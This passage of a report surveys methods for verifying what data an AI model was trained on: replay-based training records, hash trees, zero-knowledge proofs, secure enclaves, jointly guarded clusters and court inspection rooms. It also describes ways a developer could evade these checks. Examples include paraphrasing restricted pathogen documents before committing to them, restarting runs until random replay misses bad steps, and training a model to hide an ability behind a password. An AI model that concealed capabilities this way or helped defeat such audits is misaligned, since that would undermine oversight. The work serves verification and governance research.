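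Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They also inserted, replaced or removed text at evenly spaced points in training. The system detected nearly all attacks involving as much text as earlier research had found necessary to corrupt a model. A statistical check like the one Choi and colleagues proposed could not reliably detect insertions.

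### How often random replay misses a bad step

Spreading an attack evenly makes it easier for random replay to catch. If the program replays each step with probability q, and a replay always exposes a bad step, the chance of missing all b bad steps is:

Pr(miss) = (1 − q)ᵇ

With q = 1%:

| Bad steps | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Even a small part of a training run can involve a lot of text. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, each step used 491,520 tokens, so 300 steps would cover about 147 million tokens, or 1.7% of the run.

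The 100 pathogen documents from the earlier example would fit into one such step if they averaged no more than about 4,900 tokens each. Random replay would then miss them 99% of the time. If the developer trained on them in ten separate steps to strengthen the effect, random replay would still miss all ten steps 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a single bad step, the program would have to replay 95% of the run.

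Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee than this arithmetic implies, because they allow for a developer that alters only the weights, without changing their fingerprint. In that case, the guarantee relies on the replay comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the developer had altered 1,000 of 2 billion weights, this comparison would find the change once in 2 million replays, on average.

Undeclared text would normally also change the optimiser state, which the replay compares in full, so 5% is a reasonable estimate for ordinary cheating. Liu and Sharma searched for harmful changes that would evade the fingerprint and found none that preserved the model's behaviour on its training text.

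### What the verifier has to trust

The recording program runs on the developer's computers, next to code the developer controls. For their proofs, Liu and Sharma assume that the program can prove cryptographically that it ran correctly. The version they built relies on obfuscation instead because it is faster. They assume the developer cannot forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or change it undetected, and they describe some of the protections as "best-effort".

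No outside experts have fully audited the system. Liu and Sharma had an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, try to produce a false certificate, and it failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence about what a company or a state could do with months of work and a strong motive.

The certificate also doesn't cover anything that happened before the recording began. The verifier receives the starting weights, but if they come from an existing model, they may contain what that model learned from undeclared data. Jia and colleagues suggest requiring a record for the earlier model as well, and for each model before it, back to random weights. A developer could also hide data in the training code, so Liu and Sharma limit the size of the program that performs each step.

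The verifier must also register each training run in advance and count any abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could keep restarting training until the random replays happened to miss its bad steps.

### Claims and disclosure

With a training record, checking an exclusion claim takes two steps. The verifier first searches the declared data for the forbidden text. This is easy if the developer used the text unchanged, but the search may miss a paraphrase. The verifier then checks the completeness claim that the developer used no other data.

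| | Proof-of-Learning | Proof-of-Training-Data | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Checks the steps that the verifier repeats | Limits how much declared data the developer skipped in each segment | Finds exact text in the signed record, with random replay as a check |
| Exclusion | Allows a search only of the data the developer reveals | Allows a search of all declared data | Allows a search for exact wording without the data |
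| Completeness | Known forgeries can pass | Catches large or widespread additions | Catches additions across hundreds of steps, but usually misses one confined to a few |
| The verifier receives | Checkpoints, settings and the requested data | All data, code and checkpoints | Starting and final weights, fingerprints and text hashes |

Even a genuine record covers only one set of weights. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose using Proof-of-Learning to check that developers train only on data from a public trust. They note that a developer could pass the check, train the model further on other data and release that version. If the developer rents its computers, the computers' owner could compare the hash of the released weights with that of the checked weights. If the developer uses its own computers, a verifier who has the checked weights could compare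 the two models' probabilities on unusual inputs.

Training Witnesses discloses the least on paper, since the verifier can search for a text without receiving the data. To make this possible, the certificate contains a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens. These are not ordinary cryptographic hashes. If the tokens are numbers t₁, t₂ and so on, Liu and Sharma multiply them by powers of a number a, add them up and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime p. Two neighbouring hashes are then related by:

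h(r+1) − a × h(r) = t(r+L) − t(r) × aᴸ (mod p)

Only two tokens are unknown here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible pairs, which a computer can search, and only one pair is likely to fit if p is large enough. Someone who has the hashes in order and knows a and p could therefore reconstruct much of the training text. A verifier would know a and p, because it needs them to run its own searches.

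Visitors to Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard search a compact index that does not preserve the order of the hashes, so they cannot reconstruct the text this way. But anyone who already has a text can use the index to check whether it appears in the record. For exact copies, this check is far more accurate than any membership test on the finished model, and a competitor could use it to find out which sources the developer used.

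## Proving facts about the data without showing it

Liu and Sharma's index lets anyone who has a text look it up. A developer that wants more control can keep the data private, publish a commitment to it, and later prove individual facts about the data to a verifier.

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, define a commitment as hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the developer can't later pass off different data as the data it committed to. A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who guesses a record can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. Developers can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

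### Hash trees

If a developer published one hash of its whole dataset, it would have to hand over all the data to prove anything about one record. A hash tree avoids this. The developer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash, the root, is left. It then publishes the root.

Suppose a dataset has eight records and the developer wants to prove that record 3 is one of them. It gives the verifier three hashes: h₄ for record 4, h₁₂ for records 1 and 2, and h₅₆₇₈ for the second half of the dataset. The verifier hashes record 3 to get h₃ and works up the tree:

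h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)
root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the published root, the record is in the dataset. Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that a record is in a dataset of a billion takes about 30 hashes, or about 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

To prove that a record is absent, the developer sorts the records by hash before building the tree. Suppose two neighbouring records have the hashes 31 and 57, and the disputed text has the hash 40. If the text were in the dataset, it would be between them. The developer proves that it isn't by showing that the two records are next to each other in the tree, which takes at most about 60 hashes for a billion records.

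The verifier also has to know that the whole tree is sorted, since a dishonest developer could have placed 40 after 57. The developer could publish every record's hash so that anyone can check the order, but a billion hashes take up 32 gigabytes, and publishing them reveals the size of the dataset. Secret random numbers prevent someone who has a copy of a neighbouring record from recognising its hash, but a verifier who doesn't know them can't work out where the disputed text would be.

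*PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) tested proofs of presence and absence on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With a common 256-bit hash function, proving that ten images were absent took 147 hashes, and checking the proof took about a millisecond. Proving that ten images were present took 2,530 hashes and 79 milliseconds. The tree used for these proofs probably places each record according to the bits of its hash, which would make the path to a member about 250 steps long.

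All of Sun and Zhang's proofs gave the correct answer, whereas the best membership inference attack they cite was right 63.7% of the time. But membership inference works without the developer's help, and a hash tree provides no evidence about a model until someone confirms that the developer trained the model on the committed data. In Sun and Zhang's design, a government agency confirms this and endorses the dataset and model as a pair. Copyright owners can then ask whether the dataset includes their works.

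### Copies that are not exact

Hash trees recognise only exact copies. If a developer changes one comma in an article, the hash changes completely, and the developer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. This can happen without the developer intending to cheat, because preparing text for training often involves altering spacing, removing headers and cutting documents into pieces. The two sides can reduce the problem by agreeing on how to standardise text and what counts as a record.

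The developer could also build the tree from every run of 13 tokens in the data. Light editing would leave many of these runs intact, and each proof would need only about 44 hashes, even for 10 trillion tokens. But ordinary documents share many phrases, as Duan and colleagues found, so the verifier would have to count matches and compare the count with what is normal for unrelated text. This method would still miss a thorough paraphrase or a translation.

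To rule out similar text, the developer has to prove a statement about every record d in the dataset:

similarity(d, disputed text) < τ

where τ is an agreed cut-off. Similar texts have unrelated hashes, so the developer has to calculate the similarity for each record and prove that it did so correctly. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, did this for 1,020 pictures of flowers. They converted each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features and proved that none of these lists was too close to the list for a copyright holder's picture. The proof cost $108, or about 10 cents a picture.

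At that price, a proof covering a billion records would cost about $100 million, although the developer could probably reuse the lists of features in later disputes. The two sides could also disagree about the cut-off, because one that is too strict fails unrelated works on the same subject and one that is too loose passes paraphrases. A developer that knows how the verifier measures similarity could rewrite a document until it scores just below the cut-off.

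### Connecting the data to the model

A developer could commit to a harmless dataset, answer every question about it truthfully, and train its model on something else. A zero-knowledge proof of training addresses this by connecting the two. *ZKBoost* (2026), which builds such a proof for a method based on decision trees, defines the statement roughly as follows:

the developer knows a dataset D and a model W that match the published commitments, and Train(D) = W

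The verifier learns that the statement is true but learns nothing else about D or W. To make such a proof, the developer turns every calculation in the training run into equations that hold only if the calculation is correct. Training involves a great deal of division and rounding, for example. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer shows that it knows a whole number r such that:

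2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 17 divided by 5, the correct answer is 3, and r is 39 − 30 = 9, within the allowed range of 0 to 9. A developer that claimed 4 would need an r of −1, which is outside that range. The proof shows that suitable numbers exist without disclosing them.

This equation comes from ZkAudit, the system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used for the flower pictures. A developer using ZkAudit first publishes a sorted list of commitments to its records. A public source of random numbers determines the order of training, so the developer can't choose it. The developer then proves each training step, starting from random weights or a public model, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

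After that, an auditor can send any question that a program can answer from the data and weights. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer with a proof. Together, the proofs show that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, and that the answer is correct for the same data and weights. Nobody has to repeat the training or receive the data.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers and a film recommendation system. For one classifier, proving a training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision, one pass through the 1,020 flower pictures would take nearly four days on one machine. The classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

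A proof like this supports a claim that the developer declared all the training data better than methods based on training records do. Random replay in Training Witnesses would usually miss a single step that used undeclared data, but ZkAudit's proof covers every step. If the developer started from a public model, however, the proof does not cover the data used to train that model.

### Limiting the proof to fine-tuning

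In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) accept that restriction to handle language models. Their proof shows that the developer made the released model by fine-tuning a public one on committed data under declared rules. The commitment covers the data's sources, licences and preprocessing. It also covers quotas, so a developer could prove that it drew no more than an agreed number of examples from one source. The developer can hide which records it used in each step.

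The scheme covers only LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small tables added to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the smaller of the two LoRA settings tested adds two tables of 4,096 by 8. These contain 65,536 trainable weights, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original table. The developer therefore has far fewer weight updates to prove, but still has to prove the calculations that use the fixed weights.

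Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step at 2,048 tokens. The system combines the proofs for all steps into one of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. At these speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days on one machine. If independent tests confirm the figures, a company that fine-tunes a public model on licensed or medical records could feasibly produce such a proof. The proof would not help establish whether the public model's original developer had trained on a publisher's archive.

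### Systems that prove less

ZKPROV and zkLLMPoT are much faster relative to the size of the model, but neither proves that training took place.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, want a user to be able to check that a medical chatbot's answer comes from a model trained on an approved dataset. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset that includes the root of a hash tree. The chatbot's provider then fine-tunes a model and calculates how much each weight has changed. For every layer of the model, it multiplies these changes ΔW by a list of numbers v derived from secret random numbers in its commitments to the signature and the description, and adds up the results:

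B = ΔW₁v₁ + ΔW₂v₂ + … + ΔW_d v_d

The provider proves that it has a valid signature, that ΔW is the difference between the two models, and that it calculated B correctly. It also proves that it hashed its commitment to the description together with the user's question and the answer.

Namazi and colleagues argue that this ties the model to the dataset, but the equations would hold for any change to the weights. Suppose v is (3, 5) and honest fine-tuning changes two weights by (2, −1), so B is 1. If the provider instead used a forbidden dataset and the weights changed by (4, 7), B would be 47, and the provider could prove that just as easily. Their formal definition of cheating covers only a provider that uses a description the authority never signed. The hash doesn't prove that the model produced the answer either. ZKPROV therefore shows that the provider holds an approved dataset's signed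 description, which is much weaker evidence than a proof of training.

This also explains why it is fast. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop, a proof took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds to make and 0.4 to 1.1 seconds to check. The test with eight layers covered about 800,000 parameters, so these times do not show how long a proof covering all 8 billion would take.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a proof of training, but the statement being proved covers neither the training nor the training data. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Because the developer commits first, it can't alter the model after seeing the texts.

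To prove a loss, the developer has to show that it added up a huge number of products correctly, without making the verifier repeat the work. Liang and colleagues use the sumcheck protocol for this. Suppose the developer claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy add up to 9 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer adds up the cases for y and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
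2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. At that point 7x + 1 is 36.
3. The developer sends g(5, y), which is 16y + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, which gives 58. This matches g(5, 3).

A developer that falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different formula in step 1. Two different straight lines share at most one point, so a random x would almost certainly expose the lie in a later step. The real system picks x from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, and a sum with a million terms needs only 20 rounds. The verifier can't calculate the last value itself because g depends on secret weights, so the developer proves that the value is consistent with the commitment.

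Liang and colleagues report that for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for a text of 512 tokens. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer does this only once. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. Checking a proof takes less than half a second in every case. The researchers timed each type of calculation separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

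A verifier could use such a system to run a membership test without trusting the developer's interface to report the correct loss. At these speeds, ranking a canary against 99 alternatives would take about 70 to 100 minutes if each string needed its own proof. Comparing 1,000 suspect texts with 1,000 held-out ones would take roughly a day. The result would still have all the statistical weaknesses of a membership test, because the proof guarantees only that the loss is correct.

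The proof may also be too imprecise for a membership test, because it uses a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number units. Liang and colleagues say the rounding is fine enough to measure changes in loss of about 0.3, which are typical when a developer adapts a model to a new field. A membership test would need much finer measurements, since the average effect in Banaei and colleagues' experiment was only 0.022.

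### The cost for a frontier model

| System | What a valid proof shows | Tested on | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Training on the committed data produced the committed weights, and the audit answer is correct | Image classifier with 3.5 million parameters | 48–328 s per image | 10 ms per proof |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the committed data turned a public model into the released one | Language models with LoRA | 17–31 s per step | Under 200 ms |
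| ZKPROV | The provider has a signed description of a dataset and knows how the weights changed | Llama 3.1 8B, in part | 0.8–1.5 s | 0.4–1.1 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed model has the stated loss on the chosen text | Models with up to 13 billion parameters | 41–131 s per text for models above 1 billion | Under 0.5 s |

In all four systems, checking a proof is fast but making one is slow, especially for a complete training run. Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues' comparison. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate that proving 150 epochs of VGG-11 training step by step would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years. Proving a single property of the finished model, which they use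 to predict how well it handles new data, took 89 minutes.

If Kaizen's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one training step for a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 100 days. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the number in Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run, would take about 5,000 years. A developer could divide the work among thousands of machines, because it has all the intermediate weights once training is over. But a training step for a large language model covers far more data than a step in these image experiments, so the total computation would probably be much greater than this rough estimate. Training Witnesses slows training far less, but its guarantees are weaker.

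For now, a developer could plausibly prove how it fine-tuned a model, or prove a frontier model's loss on a few texts if proving times keep growing slowly with model size. Proving how a frontier model was originally trained would require an enormous improvement in proving speed.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if that improvement arrives and a developer can prove every step of its training, the proof will still concern the dataset that the developer chose to commit to. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated this dataset, and say that earlier research on proofs of training assumes the same. A developer that wanted to use the 1,000 restricted documents about pathogens could have another model rewrite them, commit to the rewritten versions and train on those. It could then truthfully prove that it trained on the committed data and that this data included none of the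 original documents.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit similarly does not protect against data manipulated before the developer commits to it. To learn what the data contains, a verifier would still need to inspect it or ask well-chosen questions about it.

The answers to those questions disclose information even though the proofs do not. ZkAudit accepts any program as a question, including one that outputs the whole dataset, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a developer may refuse to answer that one. A verifier can also learn the developer's source list by asking about 1,000 sources one at a time, at up to one bit per answer, and zero-knowledge proofs would make that list more reliable than membership tests could. The two sides would still need to limit the questions.

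ZkAudit's commitments also reveal the size of the dataset, because it publishes one for every record, and xAI counted dataset sizes among its trade secrets. A developer could hide the exact size by adding dummy records, as long as it could prove that it hadn't trained on them. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which commercial developers often keep private.

Finally, a proof about one set of weights does not show that the developer's customers are using those weights. Balan and colleagues point out that people who use a model through an online service can't tell which model is answering, and that in early 2025 nobody had built a system that linked proofs all the way from the data to the answer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that organisations quite often claim to run one program when they are running, or are suspected of running, another.

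A developer could prove that a particular answer came from the committed model, but proving 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model takes more than two minutes, so it could check only a small sample of answers this way. The auditor would have to pick the sample after the developer had given the answers, so that the developer couldn't switch to the approved model just for those. Comparing hashes of the weights would take much less computation. However, in a system like zkLLMPoT the commitment covers a rounded copy, so the verifier would also need evidence that the copy came from the model in use. Secure hardware could supply that evidence by reporting which weights and code a server has loaded, if the verifier trusts the chip.

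## Running the check where the data cannot be copied

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer keep its data on its own machines, but nobody can yet produce one for a frontier training run. It takes much less computation to put the data, the model and the test together on a machine that neither side can copy from, and to release only the kind of result both sides agreed on in advance. The developer then has to trust that the machine won't leak its secrets, and the verifier has to trust that it runs the right test.

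### Secure hardware

Many processors now offer a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of memory that the chip encrypts and isolates so that even the server's owner normally can't read or alter what is inside. The chip also hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. A remote verifier can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to confirm which program is running before sending it anything.

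In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe an audit system they built on Amazon's version of this technology. The model's provider supplies the weights, and the auditor supplies the test questions and code. Both check the attestation, then encrypt their material so that only the enclave can open it. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall result, along with hashes of the model and the test, without showing either side the other's material.

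They ran a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same number of processor cores cost $2.61 without an enclave, and a GPU cost $0.12. The enclave was about 2.2 times as expensive as the ordinary processor and 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the gap between the enclave and the GPU arises because Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU.

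Even so, an audit of training data could be done at these rates. Scoring 1,000 suspect texts and 1,000 held-out ones, each 512 tokens long, would take about six days on one server and cost about $60. It would probably take less time, because a model can score a text without generating anything. The compression is a bigger worry, because it might obscure the small differences in loss that membership tests rely on.

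This system attests to a test run on a finished model. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to training, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both with secure modes. The enclave hashes the training data, the settings and the finished weights, and the processor signs the hashes together. A verifier can then confirm that a particular dataset produced a particular model without receiving the dataset or the model.

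Large datasets don't fit in the enclave's memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, in random order, as it trains. A dishonest developer could swap records on the disk after the program had hashed them. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record d together with its position at the moment the program reads it, and multiply the results:

fingerprint = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) (mod p)

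where p is a large prime. The order of reading makes no difference to the product. If three records hash to 3, 5 and 4 and p is 11, the fingerprint is the remainder of 60 divided by 11, which is 5. If the developer replaced the last record with one that hashes to 7, the fingerprint would be the remainder of 105, which is 6.

Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a collection of novels took 425 minutes with these fingerprints and 401 without. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B took 1.4% longer. The slowdown was much larger for jobs that do little work on each record, such as computing statistics for the whole collection, which took 577 minutes instead of 332. These comparisons don't include the slowdown from the secure mode itself, because the researchers used it in both cases.

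Attested training would catch undeclared data even if it were used in only one training step, because every record the program reads changes the fingerprint. Random replay usually misses such data. The verifier would still have to inspect the training program and find out what the fingerprinted data contains. Chantasantitam and colleagues say that adding a new kind of check takes only an additional script, so a script could presumably search the data for forbidden text.

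The main obstacle is scale. Their training experiment used one GPU, and they leave training across many machines to future work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out that most widely available enclaves are on ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. Its design keeps the model's state and the checks in the enclave and gives the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU. It recomputes only a random sample of those calculations, so there is again a risk of missing a few bad steps.

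### Who might break in

Both systems require trust in the hardware manufacturer. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory, and side-channel leaks through things like timing. These exclusions are reasonable when a company rents servers from a cloud provider, but much less so under a treaty, where the developer may own the servers and have its government's help. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that hardware specialists generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation.

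A state may also distrust the chip manufacturer. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that chip companies design security features for commercial customers and rush to release new products. They also mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rival states might therefore insist on designing the security components together, or on using two security processors, one from each bloc, that shut the device down if their outputs differ.

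Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on several companies' hardware, so that each side can rely on the attestation it trusts. This protects the audit's result better than it protects the model and the test, because every machine would hold both, and a flaw in any one could leak them.

Inspecting the chips has a similar limitation. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and imaging about one device in 1,000. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But they note that stealing a model may take only one compromised device. The same sampling rate would have a 0.1% chance of finding it, so a developer worried about theft needs stronger protection than random inspection.

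### A cluster with no connection to the outside

Shavit proposes a small cluster of computers that both the developer and the verifier trust. The cluster has no network connection or permanent storage, and either a neutral party could run it or both sides could oversee it together. During training, the developer saves its data, settings and checkpoints but gives the verifier only their hashes. The verifier later chooses which parts to check and gives the cluster the hashes for those parts, and the developer supplies the originals.

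The cluster first confirms that the originals match the hashes. It then repeats short stretches of training to see whether training on the data turns one checkpoint into the next, and runs any test of the data or model that the rules require. It reports the result only as "passed" or "failed". Besides this verdict, the verifier has the hashes and perhaps a few basic figures, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which it may need to choose what to check.

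This covers only the training runs the developer admits to. Shavit therefore wants each AI chip to save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments and log the hash. Inspectors would read the logs on a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explains every snapshot. He calculates that inspecting about 770 of a developer's 100,000 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end.

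That is a very large run, and Shavit acknowledges that the scheme doesn't cover small-scale training, including much fine-tuning. A developer could pass inspection with a clean model and then fine-tune it on restricted documents, using a few chips that nobody monitors. Shavit also treats reliable checking of training records as an unsolved problem. It helps the verifier that the developer has to commit to its record before it knows which tests the verifier will run.

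### A data centre that both sides guard

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, extends the idea of the shared cluster to a data centre that rival states build, inspect and guard together. It would preferably be in a country not closely aligned with either side. Nothing would go in or out without both sides' agreement, and each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory if the other tried to seize the building.

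Both sides would also inspect the programs before running them, because a malicious test could leak secrets even through a one-word verdict. For example, a program could report "failed" whenever a certain secret number was odd, and a series of such programs could reveal the whole number. Parts of a test may have to stay hidden so that the developer can't prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest that the developer could run its own checks on those parts inside the facility.

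According to the report, states could start building such a centre immediately, but its main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The site would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies because it would hold the training data and weights of the most advanced models. Overall, the report concludes that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort.

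Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. They require verification to be confidential, meaning that it must protect models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft. They list trusted clusters among the things that still have to be built, along with tests that could detect data designed to fool a verifier who repeats only part of a training run.

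They propose using several independent methods at once to compensate for imperfect technology. They describe six: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Violators will probably be able to evade the first three until research advances. The other three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If a handful of engineers could add a dataset in an afternoon, very few people might know about it.

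### Checking that a restricted dataset was left out

Suppose a treaty forbids training on the restricted collection of 1,000 pathogen documents, and one state wants to check whether a developer in another state has complied. The procedure below is an inference from these proposals and the tests already described, not a published protocol.

1. Before training, the developer gives the verifier hashes of its data and code. A random seed computed from the hashes determines which records the developer will hold out.
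2. The collection's custodian encrypts the 1,000 documents so that only the cluster can read them, and gives both sides a hash of the list so that nobody can change it later.
3. The two sides inspect the search program and agree on what counts as a match. They might count a document as present if at least 20% of its 13-token runs appear in the training data.
4. After training, the developer brings its data, code and checkpoints to the cluster, which compares them with the hashes.
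5. The cluster searches all the training data for all 1,000 documents.
6. It repeats parts of the training and runs statistical tests to check that this data produced this model.
7. It releases a verdict of "passed" or "failed", and both sides watch as staff wipe its memory.

Shavit suggests that a random sample of the data may be enough to establish its general properties, but a claim that particular documents were excluded needs a full search. If the developer had used 100 of those documents, a 1% sample of its data would have a 37% chance of containing none of them. A full search is practical because 10 trillion tokens take up only about 40 terabytes.

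| | Brings | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The tests and the encrypted list | The verdict, the hashes and a few figures about the training run | The developer's data, sources or weights |
| Developer | Data, code, checkpoints and held-out records | The verdict and how the search works | The restricted documents |

Unlike a test through the developer's own interface, this arrangement keeps the dangerous documents from an honest developer. But the developer can't see what the cluster is searching for, so the verifier and the custodian could secretly add a rival company's archive to the list and learn whether the developer had used it. To prevent this, a neutral expert could read the list beforehand, or the treaty could require the same list for every country, so that no state could tailor it to one developer.

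The search can also produce false matches, since a restricted document may quote published papers that the developer was free to use. The two sides could measure how often this happens by first searching for similar documents that the custodian has never released. If a real search flagged a document, a person would have to check the matching passages.

Harack and colleagues allow for human assessors who would work inside the facility and send out one yes-or-no answer per question. They point out that staff can't wipe a person's memory as they can a computer's, so an assessor might have to accept a ban on working for AI companies or governments for some years or, in an extreme case, live at an isolated site. To check one flagged document, an assessor would need to see only a few passages of the training data, which limits what they could remember.

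A pass would mean that the declared data contained none of the listed documents in recognisable form. It would not rule out thorough paraphrases of them. It also would not rule out a small amount of undeclared data, unless the developer had trained the whole model on attested hardware.

### A different job for the statistical test

Because the seed picks the held-out records at random, the developer can supply the matching held-out set that dataset inference usually lacks. The verifier can search the data for a document, so it no longer needs the test to find out whether the document is there. But the test can still help to show that the data in the cluster is the data the developer actually used. This conclusion is not stated in any of the proposals above, but it follows from combining them.

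If the developer trained on a secret dataset and brings a harmless one to the cluster, the model will score the harmless data no differently from the held-out records, since it trained on neither. With 100,000 texts on each side, even a signal of 0.1 standard deviations would give a t of about 22 if the developer had really used the data, so the verifier would detect the substitution from a t near zero. The verifier could repeat the comparison for each declared source to find any that the developer never used.

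The check is valid only if the random seed selects the held-out records. A developer that could choose them itself could pick texts 0.1 standard deviations harder to predict and get the same t of 22 for data it had never trained on.

This comparison cannot reveal data that the developer added to a dataset it did use. But the verifier has the forbidden documents, so the cluster can run the memorisation test on them by scoring them at every checkpoint and looking for a sudden improvement. Similar documents that the custodian never released would serve as the control group.

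Banaei and colleagues measured an average effect of 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.031, which suggests roughly how well this might work. If the developer had used all 1,000 documents between two checkpoints, the average effect would be about 22 times the noise. If it had used only 100, the average over the whole list would be 2.2 times the noise, which is weak evidence when the cluster is testing many checkpoints. These figures are optimistic because they assume a nearly perfect reference model.

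Harack and colleagues also mention testing the finished model for abilities that it could only have learned from the forbidden data. This check would catch paraphrased documents too. However, a developer could train the model to hide such an ability unless the user enters a password.

### Lawyers at a sealed computer

Courts already use a version of this arrangement in which people inspect the data. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it agreed on rules for inspecting its training data. The authors' lawyers and experts would work in a secure room at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, on a computer without internet access. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave their phones, cameras and laptops outside. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

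Only the notes leave the room, just as only the verdict leaves the cluster, but the notes can carry far more information. An expert who spends weeks with the data will learn which sources the developer used and roughly how it organised them. The court relies on confidentiality agreements and the threat of penalties to keep that knowledge from competitors. States could not rely on either to the same extent. Still, the method is available now, and Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei let governments inspect source code under similar restrictions.

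The New York Times's suit against OpenAI shows the risk of letting one side control the machine. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of two inspection virtual machines, after the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the lawyers could not rely on it to show where the articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested. Under joint control, neither side could have changed the machine alone, and both would have had a shared log of what happened.

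### Disclosure without a check

The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, following a template from the European Commission. It does not require anyone to check the summary against the data.

The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until later in 2026. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Four of the five summaries they reviewed passed, including those for the open models SmolLM and Apertus. The one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that wealthy companies could produce good summaries, since small teams had done so.

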